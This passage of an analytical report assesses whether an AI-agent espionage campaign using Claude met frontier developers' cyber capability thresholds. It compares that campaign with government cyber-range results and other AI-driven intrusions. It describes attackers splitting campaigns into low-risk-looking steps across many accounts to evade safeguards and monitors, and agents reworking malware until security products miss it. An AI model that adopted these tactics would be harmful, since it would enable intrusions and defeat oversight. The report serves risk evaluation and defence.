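Nobody can place Claude on that scale without knowing its error rate in the campaign. The errors also differ in kind, because a failed exploit wastes one attempt, while a false report of success can misdirect every later stage.

### Hardened targets

OpenAI says the networks in its Cyber Range don't represent a hardened target because they lack defences and monitoring that could detect and disrupt the model. OpenAI presumably uses "hardened" to mean that a target can detect intruders and respond to them.

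Some indirect evidence suggests that GTG-1002's victims were not well defended. Anthropic's report mentions no victim that noticed the intrusion before Anthropic did, although Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak. In December 2025 Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* quoted Fouad Matin of OpenAI on attacks that rely on a model working for long periods. He said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". If he is right, the few organisations that Claude got into were poorly defended, and some of the other targets may have escaped because they had better defences.

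That inference is weak, because skilled intruders can also stay hidden in networks with good monitoring, and GTG-1002 worked hard to disguise its traffic. Overall, the evidence slightly favors the view that the targets were not hardened. But OpenAI had no test against a hardened target for GPT-5.3-Codex either, and it still treated that model as High.

### The model and the group's framework

The triggers mostly rule out attributing the capability to GTG-1002's framework instead of to Claude. OpenAI already credits a model with what it can do inside the best available scaffolds. Google says it tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, and applies scaffolding and extra computing power to do so.

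However, developers can measure only the capabilities that their own scaffolding brings out, and attackers may build better scaffolding. When Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had scaffolding that let the model keep working past the limit of its memory, but according to OpenAI, Irregular didn't have time to experiment with that scaffolding extensively. A group that spends weeks on its tools could get more out of the same model.

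The framework would count against Claude only if it contained judgement specific to each target, such as a list of servers to attack inside a given company. Nothing Anthropic published suggests that the framework did.

### The bottleneck to scale

OpenAI's High level depends on removing bottlenecks, and labour is one of them. In its threat model for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says that AI often helps serious attackers by reducing "human, temporal, or cost bottlenecks". Graham's rough estimate that one operator could do the work of ten describes a reduction in the human bottleneck.

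Saving labour doesn't always remove a bottleneck. Suppose a group has ten operators who each attack one organisation a week. If a model makes each of them ten times as productive, they could attack 100 a week. But if the group finds only 12 organisations a week that are worth attacking, the total rises only from ten to 12. Anthropic hasn't reported what limited GTG-1002 before it used Claude. A state-backed group may have had plenty of operators but few ways into well-defended networks.

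The case that labour was the bottleneck is stronger for smaller groups. If a gang of three can do the work of thirty with Claude, labour was almost certainly limiting it before. Because a trigger concerns the model rather than its first known user, the campaign is still fair evidence that Claude could remove that constraint for others who can build or obtain a similar framework.

### Harm and the severity bar

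The campaign's known harm is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Even if "hundreds of billions of dollars" means only $200 billion, four successful intrusions would have to cost an average of $50 billion each to reach it. Nothing Anthropic describes suggests damage on that scale.

This affects the verdict less than it might seem to, because High depends on capability, not losses. OpenAI's February threat model also covers sustained campaigns aimed at "espionage, coercion, disruption" and similar ends, which it contrasts with opportunistic crime such as phishing. GTG-1002's campaign was coordinated, ran for days at a time and used custom infrastructure, so it is the kind of activity that worries OpenAI, though on a smaller scale.

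The severity bar does affect the verdict under Google's trigger and California's law, which build harm into the wording itself.

### The strict reading

Much of the disagreement over a campaign like this comes from two ways of reading a full-operation trigger. The strict reading can be set out as follows:

1. A model meets the trigger only if it can complete a whole operation without needing human help along the way.
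2. People took part in GTG-1002's operations after choosing the targets.
3. The operations needed at least some of what those people did.
4. Therefore the campaign doesn't show a model that meets the trigger.

The claim that people took part is secure, because Anthropic had the operators' messages. The other two premises are much less so.

The demand for complete independence fits OpenAI's Critical level much better than its High level, whose wording doesn't mention people. When OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, it said it had no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy needed to steal itself or sabotage research inside the company. That is a harder standard than attacking a company on request, but it shows that a model can be High in cyber while its ability to work alone for long periods remains unproven.

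The claim that the operations needed human help is plausible if the operators corrected the AI's work, and doubtful if they only gave it permission to proceed. We can't reliably tell from the published accounts which they did. If they only gave permission, the claim is false and the conclusion based on it doesn't follow.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the campaign does not demonstrate the capability. The model could still have it. The strict reading would therefore do little to reassure a developer that takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out a capability.

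### The functional reading

The functional reading starts from what the model did to the attackers' workload:

1. A model meets the trigger if it does the labour that used to limit how many operations attackers could run.
2. Claude did most of the hands-on labour across the attack chain.
3. That labour had been limiting the number of operations.
4. The work left to people was too small to impose a similar limit.
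5. Therefore the campaign shows a model that meets the trigger.

OpenAI's own words support the premise. High is about removing bottlenecks to scaling, and OpenAI accepts in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that a High model might only "meaningfully assist" with an intrusion. But the premise risks covering port scanners, which also took over labour and which nobody wants to call High. OpenAI could exclude them by asking whether a tool saves more labour than older tools allowed. Anthropic's account suggests that Claude did, though by an unmeasured amount.

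The best-supported premise is that Claude carried out a large share of the steps. That labour had been the limit is a reasonable guess for most attackers but unproven for GTG-1002. People had little work left to do in Anthropic's examples, but if the operators also checked Claude's claims carefully, their time could have become the new limit.

For the High level, the functional reading is the better interpretation. Its conclusion is probable on the evidence but some way short of proven. That would be enough under the standard OpenAI applied in February 2026, when it took precautions because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. But OpenAI based that judgement on tests with thresholds set in advance, and nobody has set a threshold for judging a campaign.

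### Finding flaws, and why Critical is not met

Most of these problems don't apply to OpenAI's other example of a High capability, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, because it requires neither a whole operation nor a hardened target. The operator's approval also matters less here, because in Anthropic's exploitation example Claude had done the discovery and most of the exploitation before the operator approved anything.

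So Claude could meet this part of High even if it could never have completed an operation alone. The case for High on this ground would be the same if Claude had been no use after the break-in and GTG-1002's people had done all the searching and stealing by hand. A successful break-in at a real organisation is also about the best possible evidence of "operationally relevant".

OpenAI could still object that the flaws were too easy to exploit. It says that past incidents of severe harm required "advanced" exploits, and that flaws in web applications have limited operational relevance compared with flaws in operating systems. Server-side request forgery, the only type of flaw that Anthropic names, is a web flaw. Ordinary scanners can find some flaws of this kind, though they rarely write a tailored attack and test it. The campaign probably met this part of High as it is worded, but whether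 it did under OpenAI's narrower explanation is doubtful.

The campaign does not meet the Critical level on either reading. Anthropic doesn't describe any flaw in the campaign as a zero-day, let alone many of them in hardened critical systems, and it stresses how little the group relied on advanced exploits. The alternative condition requires the model to devise a novel strategy from a high-level goal. One could argue that having an AI agent link together free tools on this scale was novel in 2025, but the people who built the framework devised that strategy, and Claude carried it out. They also told Claude what to do at several points, so it was given more than a high-level goal.

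### The same campaign with the approvals removed

If GTG-1002 had written a short script that answered "continue" whenever Claude paused for permission, the model, the framework and the targets would have stayed the same.

If the operators had only been giving permission, attacks without them would work as well and run faster. The group worked roughly nine to six on weekdays, which is 45 of the 168 hours in a week. Attacks that had to wait for an operator could continue at night and at weekends. The hazard would rise somewhat and become less predictable, because no person would decide which systems to enter or which data to take.

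If the operators had been correcting Claude, the script would make the attacks less effective. Claude would pursue passwords that didn't work, break into fewer places, and perhaps be conspicuous enough for victims to notice. The hazard from espionage would probably fall, though careless intrusions can also do damage.

The strict reading makes sense only as a test of whether the model could have finished without help. If it is applied only to what happened, the original campaign does not meet the trigger and a successful scripted version does, even though the trigger is supposed to measure the model and the model is identical in both. Testing what the model could have done gives both versions the same verdict, so the operators' presence in the original no longer decides it. The functional verdict hardly differs between them, because people did little of the labour in the original.

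### The same campaign with every command approved

At the other extreme, a person would have to approve every command Claude issued. The middle of Anthropic's range for the exploitation example is 150 minutes of Claude's time. If the task involved 500 commands and the operator spent ten seconds on each, the approvals would take 83 minutes. One operator could then keep fewer than three such tasks running at once, compared with about 26 based on the published times.

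That removes most of the gain in scale but not the gain in skill. A novice who understands none of the commands could approve all 500 and get into a network that he could never have entered alone. And if the approvals become a reflex, at one second each, they take about eight minutes and the limit rises to 19 tasks. The protection comes from the person's attention, which rules about approvals can't guarantee.

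If every approval counts as a needed human step, the strict reading gives this slow campaign the same verdict as the fast original, "not met". This crude version of the strict reading also puts the fast campaign in a different class from a nearly identical scripted copy. The functional reading does better because, under it, careful approval of every command would count as restoring the labour bottleneck. It would still not cover the novice unless uplift in skill also counted. The part of High about finding flaws would probably still be met, since Claude would still be finding them.

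### How developers classified their models

In August 2025, shortly before the campaign, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections. This didn't reflect a judgment about the model's cyber abilities, because under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the only ability that required Level 3 protection against misuse was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* that, without a formal cyber threshold to check, it had run only a subset of its cyber tests. Given 30 attempts at each of 35 hacking puzzles, the model solved 18, two more than Claude Opus 4.

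The same document describes an informal threat model for cyber at Level 3, which includes "significant parallelization by elite actors". That phrase describes what GTG-1002 did very well, if Anthropic's attribution is right and a state group counts as elite. Anthropic had anticipated this kind of misuse but attached no obligation to it. Its formal policy fit the campaign less well, because it referred to sophisticated "destructive" attacks and GTG-1002 was stealing information. However, one of the policy's examples was orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect.

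OpenAI was classifying its own models at the same time, and on 18 November it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. Irregular had found that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker and showed no sign of being able to automate operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the model didn't meet the criteria, but according to OpenAI it also recommended exploring whether to evaluate cyber harm through avenues other than the two in the framework. That would have been a natural lesson to draw from GTG-1002, but OpenAI didn't mention the campaign, and the timing may be a coincidence.

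On 10 December OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High. It cited a rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* reports that the next coding model still did not reach High.

The change came on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's first model to hit High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, consistency, and whole operations in simulated networks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient. The testing company Irregular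 called the rating a conservative posture in its *Model Evaluation* and noted that the model had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

OpenAI didn't cite GTG-1002's campaign as a reason for the rating. It referred to an analysis of past incidents involving severe harm, without naming them, and the campaign would hardly qualify as one. Yet in the same document, OpenAI lists the campaign's method as a remaining risk, warning that attackers might get help by splitting a complex campaign into small steps that each look low-risk. It describes the problem as under-studied.

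The High rating brought stronger safeguards, including identity checks for users who often request risky help and a monitor that checks the model's cyber output. It isn't obvious that these would have stopped GTG-1002, because OpenAI tracks risk over time for each account, and the group spread its work over many accounts and disguised each piece.

Anthropic's later classifications changed less. In November 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.5 under Level 3. In the conclusions on its release decision, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) discusses risks from autonomy and weapons but has no heading for cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, adds one, but the formal determination still names only the thresholds for AI research and weapons.

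### Verdicts

The remaining triggers depend mostly on facts that nobody has published. Google's trigger requires an estimate of expected harm. Meta's requires a corporate network with best-practice protection. OpenAI's newer Tier 2 requires substantial uplift to small organisations, and a state-backed group is not a small organisation. California's law excludes attacks with meaningful human oversight, and the operators probably exercised some, since they questioned Claude's findings and could tell it to stop. The strict reading makes no difference to triggers that don't depend on the model working alone.

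| Trigger | Strict reading | Functional reading | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, whole operations | Not shown | Possibly met | Whether the operators' corrections were necessary; the victims' defences |
| OpenAI High, finding and exploiting flaws | Probably met on the plain wording | Probably met on the plain wording | Whether the flaws were too easy to count |
| OpenAI High, removing bottlenecks in general | Does not apply | Probably met | Whether labour had been the limit |
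| OpenAI's December 2025 paraphrase of High | Does not apply | Probably met | Whether the intrusions were complex and stealthy |
| OpenAI Tier 2 (2026) | Does not apply | Not shown | Whether a small organisation could have done the same |
| OpenAI Critical | Not met | Not met | No reported zero-days; people devised the strategy |
| OpenAI Long-range Autonomy (no threshold) | Not shown | Not shown | Operators directed the work |
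| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Does not apply | Open | Expected harm compared with a world without generative AI |
| Meta, end-to-end compromise | Not shown | Open | The victims' defences; whether other models would have done as well |
| Anthropic's policy | No threshold to meet | No threshold to meet | The campaign fits the informal threat model for Level 3 |
| California, SB 53 | Not met | Not met | Meaningful oversight; no known loss near $1 billion |
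| EU Code of Practice | Does not apply | Within the named risk | The code names a risk and leaves the level to developers |

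## Measurements of separate skills and of linked operations

Several of those verdicts depend on how much linking operations adds to a model's separate skills. Anthropic has compared GTG-1002 with hundreds of other attackers who misused Claude, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far models get through a whole attack without help. Anthropic's comparison covers the real campaign but relies on the company's own judgement. AISI's tests are better controlled but use different models and simulated networks.

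### The 832 accounts

The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues matched to ATT&CK date from March 2025 to March 2026 and include only those whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail. The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so each observation probably means that an account used a technique at least once, regardless of how often.

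If that is right, the study would list the same techniques for Vera whether she asked Claude about each stage of the Marlow break-in on a different day and typed every command herself, or gave the whole job to an agent and left it to run unattended.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. The most common use was writing malware, which 560 accounts did, and about 65 per cent had Claude disguise code to evade security software. Few used it inside a victim's network. Moving through the network, gaining higher privileges, removing data and causing damage together made up 8.7 per cent of the observations.

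The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so a longer list of techniques does not explain the higher ratings.

### How the risk score adds up

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding points for three signals:

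- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the person meant harm, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any intelligence about them. Claude graded the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was. Tools such as Claude Code score highest because they can automate actions.
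- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

The traditional security formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Suppose Vera openly intends to attack companies and gets Claude to write working malware, but Anthropic finds no victim. If her case has invented scores of 25 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the total is 55 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Guru and colleagues add the scores because they want to notice people like Vera before they use the malware. They accept that the total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

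An account can score 100 only with full marks on all three signals. GTG-1002 scored 100 even though it used 30 techniques, an ordinary number. The average score was 46.8.

Across the whole set, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (*r* = 0.27), accounting for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in scores. It is also a poor indicator of skill, since according to Anthropic the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

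### Whether orchestration set the campaign apart

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's high score to orchestration. Their main evidence is a description of Claude's actions, apparently inside a single victim's systems. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to relay commands into the victim's internal cloud network, where it collected login keys and access tokens and used them to reach other machines. It adapted when it encountered unexpected software, and it compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal. An operator then directed the download to the group's own machine.

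This is the clearest public evidence that Claude linked several stages itself. In this case, a person apparently acted before the data left the victim, a point that Anthropic's original database example leaves open.

It is much weaker evidence that orchestration explains the score. No published component of the score measures orchestration directly. The closest is the credit for a risky interface, but 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, and risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable between accounts that used only chat, only Claude Code or similar tools, or only direct programmatic access. Investigators may have considered orchestration when they judged the model's contribution or the impact. If so, the score reflects their opinion that orchestration matters and can't also be evidence for it.

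Other facts about GTG-1002 favored a high score. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets and hid its traffic, and Anthropic attributed it to a state. These facts relate to threat and impact, which account for 65 of the 100 points.

The kind of technique matters, even if the number of techniques doesn't. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts, including GTG-1002, used Claude for remote services, such as logging in to another machine over a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of high risk than lateral movement. An analyst who ignored orchestration and looked only for rare, hands-on techniques would also have noticed GTG-1002. Its use of these techniques wouldn't explain all of its lead, though, since it scored more than 40 points above the average for those 54 accounts.

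Guru and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity. When they removed technical skill from the score, the top six attackers stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, so Claude's grading of skill didn't create the high scores. To test the claim about orchestration, they would need to remove the model's contribution and the impact from the score, and they report no such check.

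The choice of accounts may also have distorted the correlation. Anthropic is likely to notice accounts that do many suspicious things or something alarming, so accounts that do neither would be missing. This tends to make breadth and risk look less related than they are among everyone who misuses Claude. It is unclear whether the study combined GTG-1002's many accounts. If it did, the group's 30 techniques came from several accounts while the median of 16 came from single ones, and the group's breadth was even more ordinary than it looks.

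The study gives good reason not to judge an attacker by the number of techniques they use. Its explanation of what does matter is plausible but rests on one well-described case. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the other accounts also let an agent run linked stages, or how those accounts scored.

Anthropic could test the explanation with records it already has. The six stages at Marlow have five links between them. The agent makes none of those links if Vera types everything herself, and all five if she leaves it to run unattended. Anthropic could count the links the agent made for each account and compare the counts with confirmed break-ins, instead of with the score, to see whether orchestration predicts harm.

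### Skill tests of the models available in 2025

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest Claude model on sale when the campaign began, had solved 18 of 35 hacking puzzles in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each, which makes a weak skill look stronger. If one success was enough to count a puzzle as solved, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve it with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to test for danger because an attacker can often retry too, but a real system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and a failed exploit may alert the victim.

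AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks and measures their skill by the estimated time a human expert would need for the tasks they can do. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the campaign, so the group must have used an older model for its attacks before the release.

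AISI's figure of sixteen minutes is how long the task would take a person, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's account of Claude working on its own for up to six hours. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and used a simple scaffold. It says both choices make its results understate what models can do.

The 80 per cent standard is also far stricter than an attacker needs. GTG-1002 succeeded against roughly four of 30 targets. If an attack had six independent stages, Claude and its operators would need to succeed only about 71 per cent of the time at each stage to get that result.

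### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database by linking reconnaissance, exploitation, stolen credentials and movement between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent as running in a simple loop with standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. When the agent's history gets too long, the scaffold condenses it.

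No model finished the range until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Later results improved quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI initially found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in two of ten attempts, but a later AISI post gives three. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. That version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems and which the earlier version had failed to complete.

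| Range | Reported | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
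| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in three of only ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the difference between three and six successes may be partly luck.

GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores on separate tasks didn't guarantee that it could finish a whole operation. AISI's suite of separate tasks includes six that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. But it failed to finish The Last Ones range in seven of ten attempts. That range is longer than any of the separate tasks, so the need to link skills isn't the only difference.

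If a run needs 32 successes in a row and each step has the same chance of success, a 30 per cent completion rate requires about 96.3 per cent reliability at each step. Raising that reliability to 98.4 per cent doubles the completion rate to 60 per cent, but a gain of about two percentage points would hardly show up in a test of a single skill.

Treating every step as equally likely to succeed is a simplification, though. If that were true, a model that finishes 30 per cent of the time should average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its failures probably clustered around some harder steps late in the attack. A person who could help with just those steps might greatly raise the completion rate.

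Anthropic's own testing of Mythos Preview put more weight on separate skills. The cyber results in the model's system card come from two sets of hacking and flaw-finding tasks and from work on the Firefox browser. Anthropic also reported that the model could autonomously find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. It restricted access to the model because of these abilities.

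### The hardened range

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder network than The Last Ones. The builders of The Last Ones arranged its weaknesses into a route, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no planned route, so the models had to find their own way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which gives the number of runs, both Astra models succeeded in every run except one, which an infrastructure fault cut short.

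Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network, which belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks malicious programs on the machines. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password that would give them control of the research section's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

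These results come close to showing a model working alone, as a full-operation trigger would require, but several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the external machines, a step the range was meant to test.

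Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Why the campaign and the ranges aren't like for like

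| Condition | GTG-1002's campaign | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | First completed April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Model | An unnamed Claude model | Mythos Preview was the first to finish | Two OpenAI models |
| Target | About 30 real organisations, defences unknown | One small, weakly defended network | One small, hardened network |
| Starting point | Outside the network | Inside the network | Outside, but with accidental access to internal services |
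| People's part | Chose targets, approved stages, corrected errors | Set the objective | Set the objective |
| Active defenders | Unknown | None | None, only automated protection |
| Success | A "handful" of intrusions, depth unknown | All 32 steps | One administrator's password hash |

The campaign came about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones alone. GTG-1002's operators and framework probably account for some of that gap by supplying what Claude lacked, since AISI used a simple scaffold and nobody corrected its agents' mistakes. But finishing the range also requires more than the campaign did. A run counts as complete only after all 32 steps, whereas a real intruder can get something valuable much earlier. An attacker who gets stuck at one company can also move on to another, and GTG-1002 failed at most of its targets.

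In other ways the range is easier. AISI starts its attack chains after the attacker has gained access to the network, so The Last Ones skips the first break-in that Claude had to manage at each of GTG-1002's successful targets. AISI also doesn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. But Zero Energy has no real users and none of the forgotten systems found on old company networks, and an administrator who reuses a password can make a real target easier than a simulated one.

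The older models' failures on The Last Ones are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. AISI's published list of tested models omits Claude Opus 4.1 but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only five runs at the full budget. If Sonnet 4.5 had a 13 per cent chance of completing The Last Ones on each run, about the campaign's success rate, it would fail all five about half the time. The campaign's rate measures something different, but five runs can't rule out a capability that an attacker with 30 targets could use.

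AISI also thinks a person steering the agent could improve its results, according to Help Net Security, but it didn't measure how much models could help a human attacker. It could do so by giving a skilled operator a few minutes at each stage of The Last Ones and comparing the completion rate with the model's rate alone. Claude Opus 4.6 would be a good model to start with, since it got halfway on average and never finished without help.

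## Other operations with more or less human control

Since 2025 attackers have divided the work between people and AI agents in many ways. Some kept more control than GTG-1002's operators did, and others gave the agent a sentence of instructions and left it to work. For each attack, it is useful to know who chose the target, who linked the stages, who approved them and who caught the mistakes. These details usually come from only one company.

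### The extortionist who let Claude set the ransom

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an earlier case in which one criminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

When Anthropic announced GTG-1002, it contrasted the campaign with this case, in which it said people had still been directing the work. The August account is less clear on this point. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods, a false story about authorised security testing and rules for ranking targets. But Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take.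 Claude also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. GTG-1002's operators decided for themselves which data to take, so Claude had more freedom over that decision in this case than in GTG-1002.

Both descriptions can be true. Suppose Vera spends all afternoon typing "go on" and "take whatever looks valuable" to her AI agent. She directs the work throughout but decides very little, so the break-in looks almost manual if we count her messages and close to automatic if we count her decisions.

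Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated session summaries, so outsiders can't count either. It didn't say who caught Claude's mistakes or whether any victim paid. Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

### A Russian-linked espionage group

The closest match to GTG-1002 is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes it among the campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based hacking group.

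According to Anthropic, a person made each targeting decision and directed Claude as it ran commands in victims' networks, collected credentials and removed data. Anthropic also says the person stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the automated workflows. The two statements probably describe different parts of the campaign, since phishing and malware maintenance were largely automated, while the operator directed the intrusions. Choosing every target was a form of approval, though Anthropic lists no specific approval points.

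GTG-20006's agents corrected one kind of failure without help. They checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and reworked it until the products no longer did, which was possible because the result of each check was clear. Some of the errors that GTG-1002's operators had to catch produced no such signal, so the difference doesn't show that GTG-20006 had a more reliable model.

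The group is known to have stolen mail from at least eight organisations, software for a military drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. That is much more than Anthropic reported for GTG-1002. Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on how the group reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, which gives some outside support for the account of the attack, but not for how Claude and the operator divided the work.

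### Two hundred companies through one supplier

In the same report, Anthropic describes a theft by a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The thieves broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers. These tokens let the holder use an account without its password.

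Anthropic says AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", but again doesn't define the work. Copying 2,100 sets in 34 hours is about one a minute, which an ordinary script could do. Agents would matter more for working out where the provider kept its customers' data and how to reach it, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of that they did.

It is also unclear what people did. Anthropic says in general that people in these campaigns set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. It says the criminals in this group of cases often gave an agent a broad goal and may not have understood the victim's systems. An operator like that could approve a step but would struggle to correct it.

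The thieves needed only one successful break-in to reach every customer's data, so the 200 victims were not 200 operations. GTG-1002's four or so successes each required a separate intrusion, so they are better evidence that a model can repeat an attack against different defences.

### Anthropic's claim that the method has spread

Anthropic says the operating model it documented in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", meaning state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Some attackers built their own frameworks, and others downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, which supply much of the same scaffolding.

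The individual cases partly support the claim. A French-speaking activist stole access to AI models from paying customers and, working alone, used it to break into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. A group in Changsha that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations.

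But a single activist is enough to add a kind of attacker to the list. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The cases show that each kind of attacker can now work this way, but not how many do. Only a small minority of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to move through a victim's network.

The Changsha group also shows that people may automate some stages and do others themselves. Its agents ran reconnaissance on foreign governments around the clock, while its members concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Anthropic says that across all the cases, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' findings.

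The American government has supplied better evidence of spread. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, a public framework for AI-driven attacks, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The warning is independent of Anthropic, though it doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002. Because ARTEX is public, attackers can now download the kind of framework that Klein called the hardest part to build.

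### What attackers left on open servers

Anthropic's cases all rest on its own records. Some attackers, however, have left their files on servers that anyone could read.

In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, found such a server in Hong Kong with 2,431 files, including attack scripts, victims' data and logs. Hunt.io describes the campaign in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026). The operators had scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries, but far fewer break-ins were confirmed, including ones at two Taiwanese companies and in government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. In the United States, Hunt.io found only scanning and unfinished copies of government web pages.

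Hunt.io concludes that Claude Code ran the commands while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model, did the reasoning. If that is right, Claude Code was scaffolding for another company's model, so Anthropic would have had few or no records of the attack, and the method that caught GTG-1002 would probably not have worked.

People seem to have been closely involved. The operators left test entries in the Thai database, and their inconsistent file names suggest that several people worked independently. The logs of Claude Code sessions cover only 8 to 12 June, and Hunt.io names no group. The files are good evidence that AI agents took part in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence of how much the agents did without help. Hunt.io also sells the search service that found the server.

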